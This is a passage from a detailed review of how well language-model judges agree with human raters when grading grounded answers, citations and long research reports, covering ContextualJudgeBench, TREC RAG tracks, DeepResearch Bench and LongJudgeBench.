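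*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a small pilot study in which the gap between two models depended on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 found a barely statistically significant difference between their answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5, judging the same answers, found many more added claims from both models and a difference of only −0.02 (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.08). Larger gaps are safer to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 12-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5 on FACTS Grounding, for example, is much larger than the measured favoritism, though its exact size still depends on the judges.

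### ContextualJudgeBench

A developer who only wants to know which of two systems is better can use a pairwise judge instead. The judge needs a rule for conflicts between criteria, such as when one answer is more complete but contains an unsupported claim. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues at Salesforce, ACL 2025) proposes an order of criteria and introduces ContextualJudgeBench, a test based on that order.

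Their judge first checks for refusals. If one answer declines to respond for lack of information, it should win only if the source text doesn't contain that information. If both answers respond, the judge prefers the more faithful one, meaning the one the source supports better. It breaks ties by completeness, then by conciseness. This order suits a legal or medical assistant, but the developer of a casual search tool might reasonably accept a small unsupported detail in a much more complete answer.

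The benchmark has 2,000 pairs of answers in eight groups of about 250. Some labels come from human ratings in earlier datasets. For the other pairs, Xu and colleagues had a language model write a flawed answer, or a refusal, to pair with a good one. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with human raters in some groups and detection of artificial faults in others. The source texts average about 1,000 tokens and the answers about 100, which is short even compared with FACTS Grounding.

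Each judge compares every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and gets credit only if it picks the right answer both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Among 20 judges, OpenAI's o1 scored highest with 55.3%, ahead of o3-mini with 52.6% and DeepSeek-R1 with 51.9%. SFRJudge-70B, a Salesforce model trained specifically for judging, scored 51.4%.

| Criterion | Task | o1 | SFRJudge-70B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
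| Refusal, when the source has the answer | Questions | 96.0% | 87.6% |
| Refusal, when it does not | Questions | 48.4% | 32.4% |
| Faithfulness | Questions | 84.4% | 60.8% |
| Faithfulness | Summaries | 59.2% | 54.8% |
| Completeness | Questions | 48.4% | 40.8% |
| Completeness | Summaries | 63.7% | 53.4% |
| Conciseness | Questions | 15.3% | 44.7% |
| Conciseness | Summaries | 27.0% | 36.1% |

The first two rows together show that o1 preferred answers to refusals. It almost always rejected an unjustified refusal, but it reliably chose a justified one less than half the time. This is a serious weakness for a grounded assistant, because the answers that o1 preferred to justified refusals were made up.

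o1 was much better at judging faithfulness in answers to questions than in summaries. The sources for the summaries are about four times as long, at 1,754 tokens against 414, so length may be part of the reason. But all the labels for the summaries come from human ratings, while many of the unfaithful answers to questions are a language model's deliberate inventions, which may be easier to spot.

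On conciseness, o1 scored near or below chance. SFRJudge-70B did better but picked the right answer less than half the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that judges prefer longer answers, and in the question group the wrong answer averages 281 tokens and the right one 116. Inconsistent verdicts would also lower the scores, because a judge that always chose the first answer would get 0%.

The judges reached some correct verdicts for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges and decide whether each correct verdict rested on the intended criterion. When they counted only the verdicts that did, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average, mostly on completeness and conciseness. This estimate is rough because GPT-4o itself scored only 45.8% on the benchmark. Telling the judges which criterion to apply to each pair helped only slightly, which suggests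 that they have trouble with the comparisons themselves as well as with the order of criteria.

Combining verdicts did not help much either. A majority vote of three judges rarely beat the best of the three, and taking ten verdicts from the same judge made little difference. Krippendorff's alpha among the judges, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, barely exceeded 0.2. FACTS Grounding's averaging may therefore reduce favoritism without making individual verdicts much more reliable.

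Xu and colleagues also found that, with sources over 1,000 tokens, six strong judges averaged 64% on pairs with the shortest answers and 21% on pairs with the longest, which exceeded 256 tokens. With the shortest sources, the two averages were almost the same (57% and 58%). This fits the idea that long answers are especially hard to judge when the source is also long. However, the longest answers are common in the conciseness group, where the judges do badly anyway, so the 21% may reflect the criterion more than the length.

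### Newer judges on the same benchmark

Later work has focused on small models trained to judge grounded answers. For *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 4,000 pairs of answers, using a language model's labels for whether each answer was factual and relevant, and whether it was right to decline. Their best model scored 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench, apparently 20 points ahead of o1.

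The two figures are not comparable, though. Coman and colleagues' model scores each answer separately, so swapping the order can't change its choice, and choosing at random gets 50% instead of 25%. If both models choose at random whenever they can't identify the better answer, the scores imply that o1 identifies it in 40% of pairs and Coman and colleagues' model in 50%. But if o1 always picks the first answer in those cases, its share rises to 55%, which puts it ahead. The fair comparison is with other reward models that score answers separately, the best of which reached 59.7%.

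Most of the improvement depends on showing the model the source text during training. Trained without it, the same 24-billion-parameter model scored about 57%. The largest gain is on justified refusals, which the model trained with the source text preferred 82% of the time. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on general human preferences, preferred them only 8% of the time. Training on general preference data seems to make a judge prefer any answer to a refusal.

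Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) found similar results with newer small models in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. On 373 pairs from the benchmark, untrained open models scored 54% to 62%, where chance is again 50%. After training on general and legal examples, their best model, Ministral-8B, reached 72.7%, and its accuracy on justified refusals rose from 30% to 78%.

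Franzone and colleagues' models do well on conciseness and badly on completeness, the reverse of o1. This is probably because of how they score answers. They add up the log-probabilities the model assigns to an answer's tokens, rather than asking the model for a verdict. Every extra token lowers the total, so short answers have an advantage. Even after training, Ministral-8B chose the more complete answer only 50% of the time for questions and 45% for summaries.

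Franzone and colleagues also left out pairs longer than 4,096 tokens, so their results don't extend to long sources. They read 40 of the trained model's errors, and 28% of these involved a choice between a faithful and an unfaithful answer, both over 200 tokens. The unfaithful answer often read fluently and closely followed the structure of the source. None of these three papers tests a frontier model from 2026, so o1's 55.3% probably understates what the best current judges can do.

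## Agreement with human raters on answers drawn from many documents

In FACTS Grounding, any support for an answer must come from one known document, but with the charity's twenty reports, the judge first has to find the right one. If two reports give different figures for the same city, the judge has to decide whether an answer that repeats only one figure is faithful. It also has to detect any city the answer omits and check that each citation points to a report that supports the sentence.

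Human graders would also have to read all twenty reports, which would take each of them about two hours. Most researchers have therefore split the job into smaller checks before comparing judges with people. Some checks compare the answer with a list of facts it should contain, and others compare one sentence with one cited passage. Both kinds make human labeling practical, but neither requires the judge to read the whole collection.

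### Coverage of expected facts

Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of a Haystack*, built ten document collections, averaging 93,000 tokens, in which they knew which documents contained each important fact. For each topic, such as students preparing for an exam, a language model listed about nine subtopics and six or seven specific facts ("insights") for each subtopic. A model then wrote about 100 documents of roughly 750 words, each containing a chosen set of insights, so that every insight appeared in at least five documents.

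A system under test reads a collection and answers a question about one subtopic, such as how the students manage stress. It writes a summary in bullet points and cites documents by number. For coverage, each expected insight earns 100 points if a bullet covers it fully, 50 if partly and 0 if not at all. For citation, a program calculates an F1 score by comparing the documents cited in the bullet with those that contain the insight. The joint score is the product of the two scores for each insight, averaged over all insights.

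In one example, the summary fully covers a tip about taking a five-minute break after every 25 minutes of study. It cites documents 79 and 80, but the tip appears in documents 8, 32, 79, 83 and 95. Citation precision is therefore 1/2 and recall is 1/5, which gives an F1 of 29. The summary partly covers a second insight, with a citation F1 of 73, and misses a third. The coverage score is (100 + 50 + 0) / 3 = 50, the citation score is (29 + 73) / 2 = 51, and the joint score is (29 + 36.5 + 0) / 3 = 22.

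Laban and colleagues paid two annotators to score the coverage of 200 summaries. GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's at 0.75, close to the 0.77 between human annotators on a smaller set. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku reached only about 0.5. The human scores cost $325 and GPT-4o's cost $7.

However, the judge compared a summary of a few hundred words with a short list of insights, without seeing the 100 documents, and the program scored the citations. The benchmark therefore tests long-context reading in the systems that write the summaries, not in the judge. The scores also include no direct penalty for made-up claims. A bullet with a made-up claim lowers a system's score only if it takes the place of one that would have covered an insight.

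*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for longer reports. It derives about 300 expected facts per question from linked Wikipedia articles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether the report covers each one. The judge's verdicts had a macro-F1 of 0.89 against human labels on 3,695 report-fact pairs. That is far above the 0.65 of the current FACTS judges, but finding a stated fact in a report is easier than establishing that a document supports every claim. The pairs also come from only 12 reports, so the result is weak evidence of how the judge handles different writing styles.

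### Sentences and cited passages at TREC

The largest comparisons of human and model labels on citations come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its RAG track tests retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds passages and writes an answer from them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) examines 45 entries' answers to 36 questions. The systems drew on 113.5 million passages and could cite up to 20 of them for each sentence.

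NIST's assessors and GPT-4o checked only the first passage cited for each sentence, to save money. They labeled its support for the sentence as full, partial or none. Passages typically had 500 to 1,000 characters, so each check involved a few hundred tokens. Thakur and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4o several cited passages at once and had the impression that it did worse.

On 22 of the questions, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The table shows how the 6,742 labels compare, in percentages of all pairs. Some cells are calculated from the published totals.

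| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full support | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 | 40.8 |
| Partial support | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 24.5 |
| No support | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 | 34.7 |
| Total | 46.1 | 35.9 | 18.0 | 100 |

GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on 56% of pairs, which gives a kappa of about 0.33. When they disagreed, GPT-4o gave the higher label 70% of the time. Most often, it marked partial support where the assessor marked none.

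If a developer accepted only what GPT-4o labeled fully supported, the false-pass rate would be 27% and the false-alarm rate 25%, measured against the assessors' labels. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy would be 74%, only slightly better than GPT-5's 70% on FACTS Grounding, even though the texts here are much shorter.

On the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The difference in questions may explain some of the rise, but people also tend to accept a label they have been shown. So the 72% is weaker evidence of GPT-4o's accuracy than the 56%. A developer who has people review a judge's labels should expect the same effect.

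Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disputed pairs from scratch. On pairs from the first 22 questions, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the NIST assessor 31%. If the new labels are correct, and GPT-4o and the assessors were right whenever they agreed with each other, GPT-4o was right on about 78% of all pairs and the assessors on about 70%.

This result is encouraging for GPT-4o, but it depends on one person's judgment. That person was also generous, rating half of the disputed pairs as fully supported, while the assessors had rated 47% of them as unsupported. Llama 3.1 405B also agreed with GPT-4o, but the two language models may make the same mistakes.

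Some of the human errors were oversights. One assessor marked "no support" for a sentence stating that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Assessors sometimes missed facts in the middle or at the end of a passage, or seem to have relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence and marked it as fully supported, or marked a sentence as partially supported because it had a similar theme to the passage.

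### Later TREC results

The 2025 RAG track used longer requests and a different judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with NIST assessors on 17 requests, again using only the first citation. The model and the assessors ranked the systems similarly, and the paper calls the model a reliable substitute for people for comparing systems.

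GPT-OSS was also more lenient than the assessors. In the published scores, counting full support as 1 and partial support as 0.5, it rated systems about 14 percentage points higher on average. The gap varied widely between systems. The assessors gave two of them 49% and 51%, while GPT-OSS gave them 80% and 57%. A developer using GPT-OSS to choose between those two would have seen a large difference that the assessors did not find.

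Model judges were also lenient about coverage. NIST assessors edited lists of key facts for 22 requests, then checked which facts each answer fully stated. Using the same lists, GPT-4.1 credited 20 systems with about 9 percentage points more of the essential facts than the assessors did. Its scores tracked the assessors' scores best when people had edited the list, and less well when models had both chosen the relevant documents and written the list.

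RAGTIME, another TREC track, asks for reports based on about four million news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) collected 17,071 human labels on whether a document supports a sentence that cites it. A dispatch error left another 7,961 sentence-document pairs unlabeled, so they used GPT-5 Mini to label them. On a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs with human labels, the model's precision and recall were both about 81%. They describe this as similar to the agreement they found when they checked a small sample of the assessors' work themselves.

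A weaker judge agreed less with human raters when ranking whole systems. Auto-ARGUE, a program that scores reports for citation support and coverage, was run here with Llama 3 70B as the judge. On reports of up to 2,000 characters, its system rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.66 for support and 0.55 for coverage when compared with rankings from mostly human scoring. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. At 0.55, the two methods order about 77% of pairs of systems the same way, ignoring ties. Auto-ARGUE put the organizers' own system at 50% coverage, compared with 23% in the mostly human scoring.

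Even these results depended on human work, because NIST assessors had written the lists of expected facts. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) makes this point about Auto-ARGUE's earlier results and calls the method only partly automated. For reports of up to 10,000 characters, Lawrie and colleagues used Auto-ARGUE alone, because human assessment would have cost too much. Its agreement with human raters at that length is unknown, even though that is only about 2,500 tokens.

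### Citation checks in deep-research benchmarks

Deep-research agents search the web in many steps and write long reports with dozens of citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced FACT, a widely used way to check those citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts each cited statement and the web address cited for it, and drops duplicates that state the same fact from the same page. A program downloads each page, and Gemini decides whether it supports the statement. A report's citation accuracy is the share of statement-address pairs that pass.

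OpenAI's Deep Research scored 78% and averaged 41 supported citations per report, while Google's scored 81% and averaged 111. Like FActScore, this percentage measures only precision, so an agent could raise its score by citing only its safest claims. The count of supported citations partly offsets this weakness.

Du and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with human labels on 100 pairs. The verdicts matched 96% of the "support" labels and 92% of the "not support" labels. If these rates hold in general, FACT distorts scores much less than FACTS Grounding does, and a 10-point difference between two agents would appear as about 9 points. But the sample is small. If a quarter of the pairs were unsupported, the 95% confidence interval around the 92% would run from about 75% to 98%. The paper's much larger human study covers the overall quality of reports, not their citations. *How Far Are We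 from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) reuses the FACT procedure with the same judge.

A later comparison, *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), found less agreement. Fifteen researchers in AI and language processing checked claims from long answers, and agreed with the judge 75% of the time on whether a single citation supported a claim and 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim as fully supported and the researcher did not. Without one system whose claims were often unclear, agreement rose to 81% and 75%. Some of the disagreement therefore came from vague writing, which can make it hard for both people and models to decide whether a page supports a claim.

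Agreement is higher on other benchmarks. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) tests GPT-4o-mini on five kinds of citation label, with 200 samples and three annotators for each, and reports kappas of 0.79 to 0.88. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had a kappa of about 0.33 at TREC, so the difference probably comes from the labels and material. The annotators agreed closely with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.81), which suggests that the categories were clear.

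A citation can also fail in ways that a support check misses, such as when a lawyer quotes a real statute accurately but applies it to the wrong situation. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) checks whether the laws and cases cited in Chinese legal research reports exist, whether the reports describe them faithfully, and whether they apply to the point at issue. The judge's labels had an average kappa of 0.82 with the primary expert's.

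Raw agreement can mislead here too. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic pipeline that includes a judge matched human labels on 96% of 50 citations. Only six were fabricated, so calling every citation real would have matched the human labels on 88%. The difference of four citations is not statistically significant.

Judges can also be stricter than people. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 of 102 claims that one annotator considered supported. The judges could label a claim "overstated", and GPT-5.2 apparently applied that label to borderline cases that the annotator accepted. As with GPT-5 on FACTS Grounding, the wording of the criteria may affect the verdicts as much as the choice of model.

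### All the documents in one prompt

A sentence can be grounded even when its citation is wrong. If the charity's answer cites report 6 for a figure that appears only in report 14, the citation should fail a citation check, but the figure is still grounded in the source documents. Similarly, TREC's "no support" label applies to only one passage, and the other 113.5 million passages might still contain support.

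Citation checks can also wrongly reject sentences that combine sources. RAGTIME counts a sentence as supported only if each cited document fully supports it alone. A sentence that compares figures for two cities and cites one report for each would fail, even if both figures are right. These checks also don't look for conflicts between documents. If report 3 supports a figure and report 11 contradicts it, a sentence that gives the figure and cites only report 3 passes.

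Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested GPT-4o as a judge on the whole task at a moderate length, giving it all the source text and summaries that people had already labeled as faithful or not. They also had it check each summary sentence against each document separately and kept the best result, so support from any one document was enough. The table gives balanced accuracy on the five datasets with several documents or sections, and the average for all eight.

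| Dataset | Sources per summary | Words in the sources | All in one prompt | One source at a time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MultiNews (news articles) | 3.4 | 767 | 52.2% | 60.0% |
| PubMed (sections of a paper) | 6.9 | 3,299 | 80.1% | 76.0% |
| ArXiv (sections of a paper) | 5.6 | 4,806 | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| ChemSumm (sections of a paper) | 15.4 | 5,975 | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| DiverseSumm (news articles) | 10.0 | 7,644 | 57.4% | 53.0% |
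| Average of all eight datasets | | | 64.1% | 63.3% |

On the two datasets with separate articles, GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance with everything in one prompt. Strict labels may be part of the reason, because Wan and colleagues counted a MultiNews summary as faithful only if people had given it the highest rating. Length doesn't explain the result, since the MultiNews articles total only about 1,000 tokens.

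DiverseSumm is the closest of these tests to the charity's problem, because its articles contain conflicting information. Checking one article at a time lowered balanced accuracy on this test by 4.4 points. Summaries that repeat one article's version and ignore another's, or that combine facts from several articles, could explain the drop, but it is small and Wan and colleagues did not test the cause. They still recommend separate checks, because the average across the tests is nearly the same and the order of the documents then has no effect.

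GPT-4o is old, and newer judges may do much better on the same summaries. But DiverseSumm's sources total only about 10,000 tokens, a quarter of the combined length of the charity's twenty reports. Testing a judge at that full length would require people to read every report and label each claim as supported, contradicted or absent. Laban and colleagues showed even the annotators they hired to write summaries only about 15,000 tokens of relevant documents, because reading a full collection was impractical.

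## Agreement with experts on long reports and long-form writing

Few people will read twenty reports to grade one answer, but an expert can read one long report in full, so researchers can compare a judge's verdict on the report with the expert's. In most of these tests the judge is given the report but not its sources, so it assesses coverage, insight, organization and similar qualities rather than whether the sources support each claim.

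### LongJudgeBench

To build LongJudgeBench, Chen and colleagues combined five existing datasets with a new one, RealDeepResearch. Together they give a judge 1,944 items to assess.

| Dataset | Texts | Mean tokens per text | Source of the expert verdicts |
|---|---|---:|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 200 research reports in Chinese | 18,013 | Three experts score each report |
| RealDeepResearch | 640 research reports in Chinese and English | 10,131 | Two annotators score each report |
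| SurGE | 164 surveys of computer science topics | 28,758 | Two experts rank the four surveys on each topic |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 526 pieces of creative writing | 3,509 | Professional evaluators score both pieces in a pair |
| VerifyBench | 316 worked answers to problems | 3,053 | At least two people check each final answer |
| MA | 120 medical reviews | 4,764 | Eight graduate students compare each pair |

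Chen and colleagues tested seven models as judges. They ran one both with and without a reasoning step ("thinking"), for a total of eight configurations. Each configuration judged in four settings: with the question alone, with a rubric, with reference material such as an expert's report, and with both. The creative writing has no suitable references. Accuracy is the share of pairs the judge orders as the experts do or, for VerifyBench, the share of answers it correctly labels right or wrong.

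The best combination, Qwen3-Max with references, averaged 67.4%. The mean of all 32 combinations was 56.4%, and only 12 exceeded 60%. The table gives the average of the eight configurations on each dataset. SurGE has two rows because its experts ranked structure and content separately.

| Dataset | Question alone | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepResearch Bench | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
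| RealDeepResearch | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| SurGE, structure | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| SurGE, content | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 57.7% | 57.8% | – | – |
| VerifyBench | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
| MA | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

On DeepResearch Bench, rubrics raised accuracy by 16 points and removed most of the differences between judges. Given only the question, the judges scored between 38% (GPT-4o-mini) and 64% (Kimi-K2.6). Given the rubric, all eight configurations scored between 69% and 72%. The experts agreed with one another 68% of the time, so disagreement among the experts may limit the judges' scores.

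Part of the gain may come from having fewer ties, most of which count as errors. Without a rubric, the judge gives each report one overall score from 0 to 10, so ties are more likely than when it scores several weighted criteria. But the rubric also improved the order of the reports. The average Spearman correlation with the experts rose from 0.37 to 0.49. This measure runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one, and it does not treat every tie as an error.

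References helped most on VerifyBench, where the reference is the correct final answer. A judge that has it can compare two answers instead of solving the problem, so the 27-point gain is weak evidence of how well judges read long texts. On the other five rows with references, the average rose only from 52.2% to 54.1%.

Judges given both references and rubrics averaged 57.9%, slightly less than the 58.7% they reached with references alone. The largest drop was on the structure of surveys, from 61% or 62% with either kind of help alone to 49% with both. Prompt length may explain some of this. The four surveys on a topic average about 115,000 tokens in total, and Chen and colleagues found that some prompts overflowed the judge's context window, especially when they also contained references and rubrics.

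### Scores below 50% and the effect of length

A judge can score below 50% accuracy without preferring the worse texts. Chen and colleagues count unmatched ties, overflows and refusals as errors, and the refusals occurred mainly on questions about criminal law. For example, suppose a judge orders 45% of pairs correctly and 25% wrongly, gives unmatched ties on 20%, and returns no verdict on 10%. Its accuracy would be 45%, although it would be right on 64% of the pairs it orders.

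Rank correlations help distinguish these cases. GPT-4o-mini with references had an accuracy of only 24% on RealDeepResearch, but its scores still tended to rise with the experts' scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.24. GPT-5.2 with a rubric had an accuracy of 20% on the content of surveys and a correlation of −0.34, so it tended to reverse the experts' ranking.

Chen and colleagues sorted the items in each dataset into four equal groups by length and compared the accuracy of four strong judges that saw only the question. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench. On DeepResearch Bench it was highest in the second-shortest group, and on the medical reviews it rose with length for some judges and fell for others. It did not fall on creative writing, where some judges did better on the longer pieces.

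Even where accuracy fell, length may not be the cause. One system in SurGE writes surveys of about 2,200 tokens, while two others average more than 42,000. The shortest pairs therefore all include a very brief survey, which may be easy to rank. The longest pairs mostly compare two long automatic surveys, which may be close in quality and so harder to rank.

### Two overrated reports

One of the failures that Chen and colleagues describe concerns computational chemistry. A user wanted to simulate an external electric field acting on a single-atom catalyst, with a program called Gaussian, but did not know how the molecule was oriented. Orientation matters because the field's effect depends on its angle to the molecule. If the molecule has a dipole moment μ (a measure of how far its positive and negative charges are separated) and the field has strength F, the energy changes by roughly

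−μF cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. Turning the molecule around reverses the sign, so a simulation at one arbitrary angle could predict the opposite of the real effect. A useful answer has to explain how to choose the field's direction, or how to cover several directions.

The report was about 12,000 tokens long. It covered Gaussian's syntax for fields, another program called VASP and other general topics, but spent only a few sentences on the problem of direction. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. Chen and colleagues conclude that broad coverage can make a report appear to answer the question.

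In another case, a user asked how to implement Anthropic's Streamable HTTP, and the 14,000-token report mainly described a different streaming feature from the same company. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and gave the report 8.85, compared with a human score of 5.37.

The gaps are almost equal, at 3.4 and 3.5 points. A judge that scored every report too high by a similar amount would produce similar gaps and could still rank reports correctly. Qwen3-Max and the human graders agree on which of these two reports deserves the higher score. The cases illustrate what a judge can overlook, but they are weak evidence of how often this changes a ranking. Inflated scores do matter to a developer who uses a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 8, both reports would be false passes.

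### Experts who give their own verdicts

Whether an accuracy of 60% is poor depends on how often experts agree with one another. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* measured this for ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of reports on computer science questions. The benchmark's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each report on relevance, coverage of expected points and two citation measures, and a program averages the four scores. Five hired experts ranked reports in sets of three by their own preference, with two experts ranking each set. This took 45 to 50 minutes per set.

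Across 600 pairs, the experts agreed with each other 55.0% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 51.6% of the time. Both figures are low partly because each pair has three possible outcomes, and it counts as a disagreement when one expert calls a tie and the other prefers one answer. The paper reports that agreement between experts rises to 82.9% when such cases get half credit. But even if all of the remaining 45% of pairs got half credit, agreement would only reach 77.5%, so the paper must have used a more generous rule.

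The judge agreed with the experts more closely when ranking the six systems (Kendall's tau of 0.40) than when ranking individual reports (0.25). Without Elicit, a system whose reports the judge tended to rate higher than the experts did, tau for systems rose to 0.70.

A smaller part of the study varied how well the experts knew the subject. Experts judged reports on existing questions close to their field, and then on questions they had written about their own research. The judge matched their preferences on 65.0% of 60 pairs in the first setting and 57.3% of 75 pairs in the second. The paper concludes that judges resemble near-experts more than deep experts. That is plausible, since a specialist notices omissions that a general researcher would miss, but a difference of eight points could easily arise by chance in samples this small. The questions and one of the systems also differed between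 the two settings. On relevance, which experts rated separately, the judge's agreement with them rose from 43.3% in the first setting to 54.7% in the second.

In *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with experts more often than the experts agreed with one another. An AI agent turned research ideas into small experiments and wrote up the results, and GPT-5.5 compared the write-ups in pairs. Fifty people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise each compared one of ten pairs, with five people per pair. GPT-5.5 matched 68% of their verdicts, while two people who had judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time.

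GPT-5.5 could beat a typical expert on this measure just by siding with the majority, so its higher score does not make it a better judge than an expert. Suppose 70% of experts prefer the same report in each pair. Two experts chosen at random would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a judge that always picked the more popular report would agree with 70% of them. Under these assumptions, 68% is close to the highest possible score. But with only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%, so the judge's lead over the experts may be due to chance.

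Huang and colleagues found closer agreement on DRBench Pro, where a formula turns the judge's verdicts on expected facts into scores for breadth, depth and overall coverage. Three experts independently rated 72 reports, six on each of 12 questions, for breadth, depth and overall quality. The average Kendall's tau between the formula's rankings and the experts' was between 0.70 and 0.75, which means that, ignoring ties, they ordered 85% to 88% of pairs the same way. The choice of formula also mattered. On overall quality, the formula's Spearman correlation with the experts was 0.83, compared with 0.60 for a simple measure of coverage that ignored how the facts were related.

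Agreement was also easier to reach on this task because the experts rated breadth and depth, which the formula is designed to measure, and averaging three ratings removes some individual taste. Overall preferences depend on more than breadth and depth. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, one expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to citations.

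Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. The same paper found that agreement rose considerably when the comparison included only three systems of clearly different quality. A judge's agreement rate on one set of systems is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another, particularly if a developer wants to compare two similar versions of one model.

### Annotators who review the judge's scores

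Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, report a much higher figure, 97.5%, but they asked people a different question, whether the judge's scores were reasonable. GPT-4.1 had scored ten research reports on a total of 254 criteria. Five annotators saw each score with the judge's explanation, and they marked the score as reasonable in 1,238 of 1,270 cases.

An annotator who would have given a report a 6 may accept a judge's 7 as reasonable, and perhaps an 8. Annotators could therefore approve almost all of a judge's scores even if it ranks many reports differently from experts. Seeing the judge's verdict first can also influence people, as it probably did when TREC assessors saw GPT-4o's labels before giving their own.

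In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, experts reviewed passages where they had disagreed with the judge about relevance, this time after seeing the judge's reasons. They kept their own answer in only 15% to 17% of cases. In the others, they either switched to the judge's answer or accepted it as a subjective but viable choice. A study like that of Shi and colleagues would have counted most of these disagreements as approval.

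Shi and colleagues also report high agreement among their annotators, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. The value is high mainly because the annotators rarely objected to a score. Their 32 objections fell on 29 criteria, so at most three criteria drew an objection from more than one person. All five annotators approved 88.6% of the criteria, close to the 88.0% expected if they had objected at random at the same rate. They therefore hardly agreed about which scores were wrong. Mixing in deliberately altered scores would show whether annotators reject bad ones.

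### Prompts tuned on the test reports

In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) collected independent scores from three experts, who rated 120 reports for quality, redundancy and factual support. The researchers then rewrote the judge's prompts by hand until its scores came close to the experts' averages. They reported the judge's agreement with the experts on the same 120 reports they had used to adjust the prompts.

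The result shows how well a prompt can fit one set of scores. Some of the changes may help only with those reports or those three experts. Jacovi and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they chose the best of seven templates for FACTS Grounding. Researchers can avoid it by tuning the prompt on some of the reports and measuring agreement on the rest.

With the final prompts, the judge's quality scores differed from the experts' by 0.72 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. Fan and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but whether it is depends on how much the reports varied in quality, and one system, Qwen DeepResearch, wrote all 120. If the experts' scores were spread evenly between 2.5 and 4, a judge that gave every report 3.25 would be off by less than 0.4 points on average.

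The error is also large compared with the differences the judge has to measure. In the main results, the four systems' average scores for overall quality ranged from 2.93 to 3.54, a spread of 0.61. Averaging over 100 reports per system reduces random errors but not a preference for one system's style. Fan and colleagues also ran a ranking test with three reports per query, and *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* lists the agreement as 61.1%. This is close to the agreement other studies found with experts who judged independently.

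### Labels from another judge

Researchers can avoid the cost of experts by having a language model supply the "correct" verdicts. Long-form RewardBench, a 2026 benchmark by Hui Huang and coauthors, tests whether reward models prefer the better of two or more long answers. According to Chen and colleagues, the benchmark's answers average about 3,000 tokens, and a pipeline built on a language-model judge produced most of its labels.

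The test is partly circular because a model judge wrote the labels. Suppose that judge labels 75% of the pairs correctly. A flawless judge would then score 75%, and a copy of the labeling judge would score 100%. A judge from the same model family could also score well by sharing its biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A high score therefore shows that a judge agrees with the labeling judge, and is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that people have checked the labels.

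### Do stronger judges agree more with experts?

In these studies, newer and more capable models do not reliably agree more with the experts. On LongJudgeBench with the question alone, GPT-5.2 averaged 46%, while Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, averaged 55% without thinking. GPT-5.2 was still the best judge at checking answers on VerifyBench without a reference, at 71%. Its low average comes from comparisons of reports and surveys, where ties and failures also count against it. Turning on thinking lowered Qwen3-32B's average across settings from 57.6% to 52.5%, although it helped on RealDeepResearch.

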